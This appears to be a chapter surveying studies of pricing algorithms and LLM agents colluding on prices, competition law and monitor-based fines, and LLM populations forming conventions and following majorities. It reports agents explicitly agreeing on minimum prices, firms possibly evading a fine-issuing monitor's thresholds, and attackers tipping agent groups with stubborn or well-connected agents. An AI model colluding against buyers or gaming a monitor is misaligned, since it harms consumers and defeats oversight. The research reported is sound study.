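The experiment's main weakness was that the programs learned slowly. At middling settings they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which at one price every five minutes is about eight years. They began to raise profits much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. But what the programs learned mostly worked only with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, *Δ* dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A regulator who tests a seller's program against a stand-in may therefore see much more competition than exists in the real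 market.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing habits. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the study relied on adoption decisions by the stations' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

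Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins only for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted one. In their 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose 28 per cent where both stations adopted and did not change where only one did.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station estimate demand, because a station with no rival should then have gained too. It fits with the programs affecting one another, but it does not show how, since the researchers saw prices and not the programs' rules. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss a more familiar route to high prices, in which a software supplier acts as a hub that coordinates its customers.

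### Sellers run by language models

Pricing agents built on language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours if the agents set a price every five minutes. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for its next decision. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer.

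Prices rose well above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the one that repeated the instruction to do nothing to undermine profitability, profits came close to those of a monopolist. Under the other, which included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, the price averaged $1.69 and profit averaged $28.6 over the last 50 rounds, which gives a *Δ* of about 55 per cent.

The agents may have kept prices high because some of their notes warned against starting a price war. To test this, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning and reran the next decision. The price rose by about 4 cents. Replacing the notes with plans to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the notes influence prices and don't just explain decisions after the fact, although the researchers also erased other notes each time.

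The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker here than for Q-learning. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent on average in the next round. A response that mild would leave undercutting profitable. Either the agents react more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, or they keep prices high because they expect a price war, even though one would hardly happen.

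Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game with larger groups, in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price and each was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. This shows that removing the channel in which agents make an agreement need not remove the coordination, although matching prices do not by themselves prove collusion, because competitors with equal costs may also end up at the same low price. The researchers could not just remove the board as well, because buyers also need to see prices.

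### Long training, identical sellers and the wording of prompts

Sceptics of the Q-learning results, among them den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argued that firms would not adopt programs that take so long to train and that a smarter rival could exploit. Fish and colleagues reply that language models are already trained and perform well in many settings. In February 2026 they repeated their experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, both well above the competitive level, though profits were further from the maximum than GPT-4's had been.

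Later evidence better supports the criticism that slow learners are easy to exploit. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete with older learning methods in a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. One kind of language-model agent took 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. A seller therefore has a reason to replace an older program with a language model even if prices do not rise, and doing so changes which programs compete in the market.

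Bichler and colleagues also found that competing algorithms often do not keep prices high. They paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with themselves for 10 million rounds. In 20 of the 21 markets without an algorithm called UCB, prices ended near the competitive level. When both sellers used UCB, which favours prices it has tried too few times to evaluate, prices stayed close to the ceiling. The choice of learning method can therefore decide the outcome, so a single result is weak evidence about pricing algorithms in general. Abada and Lambin have argued that some apparent collusion comes from poor exploration, where programs stop experimenting before they learn that a lower price would earn more.

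Another objection is that most experiments pair a program with a copy of itself, and agents that reason alike may coordinate more easily. Anthropic links the loss of competition in its game to how similarly its agents behave. Fish and colleagues partly tested this objection by giving the two GPT-4 agents different prompts. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent told about the benefits of a lower price earned more than the other agent.

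*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) paired language models from different companies in a market where firms choose how much to produce. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, the three mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and the three pairs of identical models averaged 3.0. Mixing models therefore did not make the market more competitive, at least among GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast.

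More fundamental differences between sellers can bring high prices down or help create them. In one experiment by Bichler and colleagues, a language model that kept its price high competed with a fast-learning algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the language model and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell. In another experiment, the language model competed with a much simpler program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the language model charged exactly the same price as the program. The two split the buyers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the ceiling. This was a single run,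 but it shows how a pricing rule that looks harmless can push prices up when a competitor matches it.

The objection about wording is largely right, and this sensitivity to wording makes agents harder to control. In auctions, Fish and colleagues found that agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid almost their full value, and their average profit was 0.6 per cent of the item's value. Agents reminded that lower bids are cheaper often bid far less and averaged 11.5 per cent. But the effects of wording are hard to predict. Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will compete harder, because later punishment matters less to them. When the researchers told pricing agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

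The information agents receive can affect their prices as much as their instructions do. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In the first, the agent saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even when their goods were identical. In the second, the agent received a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and chose how often to use each price until the next summary. Two of these agents ended up near the competitive price.

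To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market for differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. The largest effects came from hiding the rival's prices and from replacing the full history with a summary, although results varied widely across the five runs of each version. An auditor who reads the prompt and knows the model could therefore still misjudge the prices. Hiding information from only one seller may not be enough to prevent high prices. In some mixed markets, an agent that saw its rival's prices kept its own price high, and an agent that did not see them used its own sales to find a price just below that level. The first agent occasionally lowered its price to win back buyers, but both agents' prices could stay above cost.

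### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law in most countries treats an agreement to fix prices as a serious offence. It generally allows a seller to watch its rivals and respond to them independently, since competition requires this. Prosecutors usually prove an agreement with evidence such as messages, meetings or testimony. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied left no such evidence, because neither the programs nor their owners had communicated.

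Looking for bad intentions may also fail. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a language model whether it will collude, is told it will not, and uses it in good faith alongside other merchants who have done the same. US officials have signalled that ignorance will not be an excuse. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice told an antitrust conference, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But his department still has to show what offence the company committed.

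Recent laws in the United States mostly target shared software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It bars businesses from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. The law also makes it easier to bring such cases to court. A 2025 New York law bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners. These rules address the hub that Clark and Ershov describe. They fit less well when each seller runs its own agent, sees only public prices and has no agreement with the others.

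Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulation of the market, which it cannot do with a human manager. For the test to work, the agency would need every seller's program, including anything the program had learned or written in its notes, because trained programs behaved quite differently with new partners. For language models, it would also need the prompts and the exact format of the market data they received.

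Another approach is to regulate the learning method. Theorists have proved that prices in the identical-goods game become competitive if both sellers' programs have no "swap regret". A program has no swap regret if, in the long run, it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. An authority could in principle check this from records of prices and sales, without having to establish the seller's intent. The guarantee does not cover language models, whose behaviour follows no such rule. A seller that profits from high prices also has no reason to adopt the method voluntarily.

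### Fining language models that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties work better than instructions. They built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which had found that language models divide markets between themselves. Two firms each make two products and choose how much of each to produce, and the price of each product falls as its total output rises (*Cournot competition*). Each firm has a cost advantage in one product. In the original experiment, firms often ended up making about 80 units of that product and 5 of the other, without communicating directly.

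The new study compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked public market data for warning signs, such as firms changing output together or one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was temporary exclusion from the market. Firms could earn back good standing, and each round's prompt included their current status.

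| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average on the scale of 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with the ban than without it. Fines reduced market division in all six pairings of models. As with fines for free-riders, the penalty has to be larger when the monitor acts less often.

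The threat of penalties alone was seldom enough. The monitor intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 exclusions. Because it restrained the firms by correcting them repeatedly, it would have to keep running for as long as the firms operated.

The study's measure of collusion is also a problem. It combines how far each firm specialises with how far one firm dominates each product, and the monitor penalised firms for much the same things. The firms may have learned to avoid the penalised pattern without giving buyers a better deal. In the original experiment, a high collusion score did not always mean a high price. A product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit the firms made of it, and a unit cost $40 or $50 to make, depending on the firm. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms make about 47 and 27 units of each product, and the price is $63.33. If they make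 80 and 5 instead, the scale counts it as severe collusion, but the price is only $57.50, and each firm earns slightly less than at the equilibrium.

Profits fell under the fines, from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run, but the fines themselves account for part of the drop. A test of whether the fines lowered prices would have to measure what buyers paid. It would also need more than two firms, and firms that actively look for ways around the monitor's fixed thresholds, both of which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave to later work.

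## Language models that settle on a shared word

In the pricing experiments, some prices earned sellers more than others, but groups of language models also converge when every option is equally good and an agent gains only by matching its partner's choice. People solve such problems with conventions, like driving on the left or answering the phone with "hello". A convention can arise without a planner, from many separate attempts by pairs of people to match each other.

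### The naming game

Researchers study this process with the *naming game*. Two agents, picked at random from a population, each choose a word from a short list without consulting each other. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each then sees the other's choice, and another random pair plays.

In the version in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, its score and its last five games. The prompt described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a population, so agents had no reason to aim for a word that everyone would share. Once a group shares a word, it is in a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that changes its word alone stops matching. This is true of every word on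 the list, so the payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the group will reach, as with the two robots and their corridors.

The study measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between the letters Q and M. An agent with no history picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one match it repeats its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch it switches 97.3 per cent of the time. Suppose agents 1 and 3 begin with Q, and agents 2 and 4 with M. Agent 1 meets agent 2, and agent 3 meets agent 4. Neither pair matches, so all four switch. Agent 1 then meets agent 4, and agent 2 meets agent 3, but again neither pair matches.

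| Agent | Round 1: said, heard | Round 2: said, heard | Chance of saying M in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| 2 | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| 3 | Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| 4 | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |

Every agent has now said and heard each letter once. Agents 2 and 4 return to M 85 per cent of the time, but agents 1 and 3 return to Q only 45 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. With the actual rates, the chance that all four agents say M in round 3 is about 22 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent for Q.

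Matches then make M's lead permanent. Agents that matched in their second game repeated the same letter in their third at least 98.9 per cent of the time. As M spreads, an agent that says Q mostly meets partners who say M, so it usually fails to match until it switches.

### A preference that appears only in groups

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, usually in groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters. Groups of every model came to share one letter. They did so by round 15, except for groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. Each round has as many games as the group has agents. Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds, and groups also agreed when choosing from the whole alphabet.

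When agents could choose only Q or M, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference in its first choice. Even so, all 40 groups of Llama 3 settled on M, as did all 40 of Llama 3.1, 36 of the 40 of Llama 2 and 26 of the 40 of Claude. The evidence that Claude groups favour M is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence for Llama 3 is much stronger, and its groups cannot have been magnifying a slight initial preference for M, because its agents picked M in only 48.7 per cent of first choices.

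Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*, meaning that interaction makes a group favour one of several equally good options more than its members' first choices would suggest. It comes from the way agents respond to their histories, so testing an agent with an empty memory cannot reveal it. Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose almost evenly between two random strings of characters at first, but by the second game it chose one of them 63 per cent of the time.

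Testing one agent is sometimes enough to predict what a group will choose. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups.

### From two agents to a million

Calling a language model for every choice is too slow for very large groups. For Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the solution was to record a model's behaviour once and reuse it. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 different histories, including the short ones from early in the game. The researchers put each history into a prompt and read the scores that the model gave to the possible next words. They kept only the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the two permitted words and turned them into a probability:

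*P*(word 1) = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / [e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)].

The *temperature* *T*, set here at 0.5, controls how random the choice is. A simulated agent looks up its history in the resulting table and picks a word at random according to the listed probabilities. In an earlier version of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared 64 of these probabilities with the words that Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote. Four differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about three. The method let the team simulate groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

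The study covered Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It could amplify a preference, as when groups of GPT-4o or Llama settled on "Mexican" over "American" more often than single agents picked it. It could create a preference where single agents had none, as with "White" and "African". It could also reverse a preference. Single GPT-4o and Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups tended to settle on "gay". Group preferences could also differ between models that started out alike. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama towards "his".

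With every model and word pair, one word won more often as the number of agents grew, until no run ended in agreement on the other. When GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", 59.9 per cent of runs ended on "African" with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with a hundred and 100 per cent with a thousand. The group size at which the other word stopped winning ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

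Testing only one group size can therefore be misleading. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested a group of five would have missed it. In Quadir's article, Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, advises testing a range of sizes.

### Why large groups are more predictable

An invented rule, much simpler than a language model's, shows how size removes uncertainty. Suppose that in each round every agent hears three words from random members of the group. It then says M if at least two of them were M. If only one was M, it still says M one time in ten, but it makes no such exception for Q. If a share *m* of the agents say M in one round, the share in the next is

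*m*ₙₑₓₜ = *m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + 0.3*m*(1 − *m*)² = *m* + *m*(1 − *m*)(1.7*m* − 0.7).

The share rises if *m* is above 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent, and falls if it is below. In a large group that starts evenly split, the share rises from 50 per cent to 54, 59, 66, 76, 87 and 96 per cent. This group always ends on M, even though an agent that has heard nothing chooses by tossing a coin.

A small group can start on the other side of the dividing line by chance. If ten agents each choose between M and Q by tossing a coin, there is about a 38 per cent chance that four or fewer will say M, and the group will then tend towards Q. The chance of starting below the line is about 4 per cent with 100 agents and practically zero with 1,000.

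Flint and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all 1,365 histories. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with history *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with history *i* will have history *k* after playing an agent with history *j*. In an infinitely large group,

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. The term −*x*ₖ represents agents leaving history *k*, since every game adds an entry to an agent's memory. The double sum represents agents arriving at *k*, where *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is the chance that a game pairs histories *i* and *j*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that such a game leads to *k*. An agent whose history stays the same counts in both terms. Physicists call this a *mean-field* equation because it treats each agent as if it met the average of the whole group rather than particular neighbours.

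The group stops changing when departures and arrivals balance, as they do when everyone remembers only one word. The researchers then checked whether the group would return to that state after a small disturbance. In the 2025 version of the study, it would return for both words in all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, so the losing word would also work as a convention. However, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), whose title refers to norms in language models, notes that large groups starting without a history never settle on the losing word.

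Predictable groups do not always agree. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on either word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". The equation explains this too, since in each case at least one of the two possible agreements was unstable and neither was firmly stable.

These results give an operator some ability to predict a group's choice. A large group's choice may be almost certain when a small group's is close to a coin toss, and the researchers were able to calculate the large group's choice from tests of a single agent. But those tests had to cover every history the agent could have. With the ten letters of the original experiment instead of two words, an agent would have about ten billion possible histories. An agent that reads long messages could have far more, so this method would be impractical for most deployed agents.

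### Overturning a convention

A *committed minority* is a set of agents that always use the same word, regardless of what others use. In the invented rule above, suppose that everyone uses Q and some agents then commit to M. The tipping point is about 6.7 per cent of the group. With 5 per cent committed, M rises to about 10 per cent of all choices and stays there, but with 7 per cent it spreads until everyone uses it. Moving the group from M to Q takes a committed minority of about 12.8 per cent, because the rule favours M. In both directions, the group keeps using the new word after the committed agents leave.

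Flint Ashery and colleagues found tipping points like this in groups of language models. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn an established letter within a limited time, usually 30 rounds.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
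| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, whereas in groups of Llama 2 agents, committed agents could not overturn M even when they made up half the group. An operator who measured the threshold for one model or word would therefore learn little about the threshold for another.

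How agents are connected also affects how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded probabilities to simulate groups in which each agent could meet only its neighbours in a network. In one network of 10,000 agents, a few had many neighbours and most had only a handful. A minority placed among the best-connected agents typically needed to be about 3 per cent of the group to succeed. Minorities placed at random needed 16 per cent, and those among the least connected needed 35 per cent. An attacker could overturn a convention by adding well-connected agents that stick to one word, without hacking any existing agent or sending it a deceptive message. An owner could use the same method to steer a group towards a better convention.

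Giving each agent fewer contacts usually made conventions easier to overturn. With Phi-4, a randomly placed minority typically had to make up 29 per cent of the group to overturn the favoured word when any two agents could meet, but 13 per cent when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Llama's favoured words, however, became harder to overturn.

In rare cases the network changed which word the agents settled on. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet, they always chose "she" over "he", but with four neighbours each they chose "he" in 95 per cent of runs. Llama agents with four neighbours each could also agree on "young" or "old", which they never did in large groups where everyone could meet. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every game, the agents again failed to agree. A test at the right group size can therefore still give the wrong answer if it connects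 the agents differently.

### Remembering experiments instead of forming conventions

The naming game is well known in social science, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply reproduce published results. They showed the game's prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the same choice. Fewer predicted that the group would converge.

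Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked answered that it was playing a single partner. Repeating the first successful word forever would work in such a game, but it would prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs would settle on different words. Remembering that groups converge would also not explain why Llama 3.1 gave up a word that everyone already shared.

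Recall may well help to explain why agents agree at all. But it poorly explains why the winning word depends on the number of agents, or which word wins, since the literature does not predict M over Q. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the original program favoured agreement by narrowing an agent's options after a match. The simulations by Flint and colleagues have no such rule and only drop the oldest game from memory when a new one arrives, yet nearly all their groups still converge.

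Agents may also agree because they start with the same preferences. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve openly available models and found that conventions formed mostly this way when every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. This is a good reason to distrust experiments that show every agent the names in the same order, but it is a weaker objection to the work of Flint Ashery and colleagues, who shuffled the list for every agent in every game.

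Whether the behaviour comes from memorised training text or from interaction may not matter much to someone who runs the agents, because deployed agents were also trained on the literature. But if agents coordinate because they recognise the game, they may behave differently in tasks that do not resemble it.

### Identical agents and choices that do not matter

In most of these experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. A group that mixes models may not converge. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) describes a group of ten in which eight agents running on Qwen or TinyLlama used "sol", while two running on Yi used "vel". The same split appeared in all three runs in which agents met at random. Agents running on Yi could coordinate among themselves, so the failure to converge came from mixing models.

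The words also had no meaning within the game, so the results for pairs such as "straight" and "gay" do not reveal a model's social views. Either word earned the same points, and the points had no effect outside the prompt. If one option were faster or safer, that advantage might outweigh the small differences in how agents respond to their histories. Flint and colleagues call the mismatch between individual agents and the group "collective misalignment", but they distinguish it from a conflict with human values.

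When agents briefly explained their choices to each other, larger groups again became more predictable. Size can have the opposite effect when agents see everyone's choice instead of one partner's. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes experiments of this kind in which some groups grew too large to agree.

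## Language models that follow the majority

The agents in the naming game met one partner at a time and earned points for matching. Agents that share a forum or vote together often see the whole group's views at once, and they may follow the majority even without a reward. Psychologists call this *conformity*. In 1951 Solomon Asch showed that people often abandon a correct judgement when a unanimous group contradicts them.

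De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured conformity in nine language models. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political but some harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". A typical group had 50 agents running on the same model, each holding one of the two opinions. At every step a program picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and could not see their own previous answer.

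### The pull of the majority and the agent's own lean

Let *m* be the number of agents that support opinion A, minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula gave the chance that an agent would choose A:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

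The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at *β* = 0 they choose at random. *h* is their own preference, positive if they favour A and negative if they favour B. An agent with *h* = 0.1 is equally likely to choose A or B when B leads by ten percentage points.

The table applies the formula to agents with *β* = 2 and either a weak or a strong lean towards A.

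| Share of the group supporting A | Chance of choosing A, *h* = 0.1 | Chance of choosing A, *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 31% |
| 40% | 40% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 88% | 96% |

Support for A grows when an agent's chance of choosing A is higher than the share of agents that already support it. With the strong lean, this is true in every row, so the group ends up supporting A from any starting point. With the weak lean, the tipping point is at about 40 per cent. A group that starts above it ends up almost entirely on A, while one that starts below it loses supporters of A until they make up only 3.5 per cent of the group (*m* = −0.93). Support then stays at that level because the large majority for B outweighs the agents' lean towards A.

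### How strong a lean prevents lock-in

If all agents chose again at balance *m*, the new balance would on average be 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. The group is therefore at rest when

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-curve given by the right side of the equation crosses the straight line given by the left side. With a weak lean, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable, and the middle one is the tipping point. A stronger lean towards A shifts the curve, and the lower two crossings move towards each other until they merge and disappear. After that, the group can no longer get stuck on B.

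At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line, so its slope is 1. The slope of tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] is *β*(1 − tanh²[*β*(*m* + *h*)]), which at a point of rest is *β*(1 − *m*²). Setting this to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*). If we put this value into the equation above and solve for *h*, we get the limit

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck against its own lean only if *β* is above 1 and the lean is weaker than *h*_c. For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27, which lies between the two leans in the table. It is 0.14 for *β* = 1.5 and 0.43 for *β* = 3, so stronger conformity requires a stronger lean to overcome it.

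The condition that *β* must exceed 1 is the same as the condition on *g* for an amplifying loop, because in a group with no lean, a small majority *m* becomes about *βm* once everyone has chosen again. Physicists use the same equations for magnets, which can stay magnetised against a weak outside field. They call such a state *metastable* because random fluctuations would eventually push a finite group out of it, although this may take an extremely long time.

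### Which opinions were at risk

Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70 per cent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups still switched to self-identification and others did not. When 90 per cent started with it, nearly all groups kept it. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, never stayed with the less favoured opinion in the gender pair.

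More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, starting groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the less favoured opinion. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered. An operator could therefore find many of the risky topics by questioning one agent about invented groups, without running a population.

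In the study's title, "misalignment" means that a group supports the opposite of what it would choose if its members started evenly split. The group's opinion need not be false or harmful. For example, agents that lean towards cats but settle on dogs count as misaligned. If the agents' original lean were harmful, conformity could even keep the group from adopting it.

The prompt also gave agents little information besides the others' opinions. It contained no arguments and no task, and the researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the S-shaped curve but changed *β* and *h*, so the same pair could be at risk under one wording and safe under another. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew with group size, while the agents' lean tended to weaken. This is consistent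 with the finding that large groups in the naming game reliably reach the favoured word, because those groups started with no history rather than with a large majority for the other word.

All of these groups ran on a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in groups of 24 and started each model with a different meaningless label. In all seven families, the group most often ended up with the strongest model's label. Larger models tended to repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, which kept them from drifting towards the others' labels. When three models of similar size from different families met, none clearly dominated.

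### Agents that never change their answer

De Marzo and colleagues then added committed agents, which they call stubborn agents, like those in the naming game, and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opinion it had not favoured, and the group stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, the group went back to its old opinion as soon as its 225 stubborn agents were gone.

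The formula predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to change a group's opinion. Let *z* be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, and let *s* be 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. The ordinary agents then react to the balance of opinion among all agents, (*m* + *zs*)/(1 + *z*), instead of to *m*. For *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, moving a group of 50 from A to B takes 15 stubborn agents, and moving it back takes 6. Between those thresholds, the group's opinion is path dependent: two groups with identical members can hold opposite opinions because their histories differ, even though the members have no memory.

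Removing the stubborn agents does not undo their effect, so a group may keep the opinion an attacker pushed even after an operator finds and shuts down the attacker's accounts. The attacker may not need many accounts, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few accounts that post very often could have the same effect as a crowd. But the group's only memory in this experiment is the list of opinions that each agent reads. If someone controls that list, they could show the agents an even split for a while, and the formula predicts that the agents would return to their own lean.

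### Information cascades

Agents that can revise their opinions have a chance to recover, but often each agent decides only once and leaves a record, such as a rating, that later agents see. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead to an *information cascade*, in which people ignore what they know because of what others have chosen.

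Suppose agents choose in turn between two software libraries, one of which is better. Each runs a quick test that identifies the better library two times out of three, and sees the earlier agents' choices but not their test results. If the first two agents choose the same library, the third should choose it too, even if its own test disagrees, because two tests outweigh one. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, so it and every later agent are in the same position. If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the position the first was in.

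The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. One group in five therefore ends up on the worse library, however many agents join later. If 101 agents had each followed their own test and then voted, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. The group can fail even though every agent weighs its evidence correctly, because the agents' choices stop revealing their own test results.

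### Music Lab with language models

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested for such effects in people in an experiment called *Music Lab*, published in 2006. Participants were divided into separate "worlds", where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in worlds where participants saw how often others had downloaded each song.

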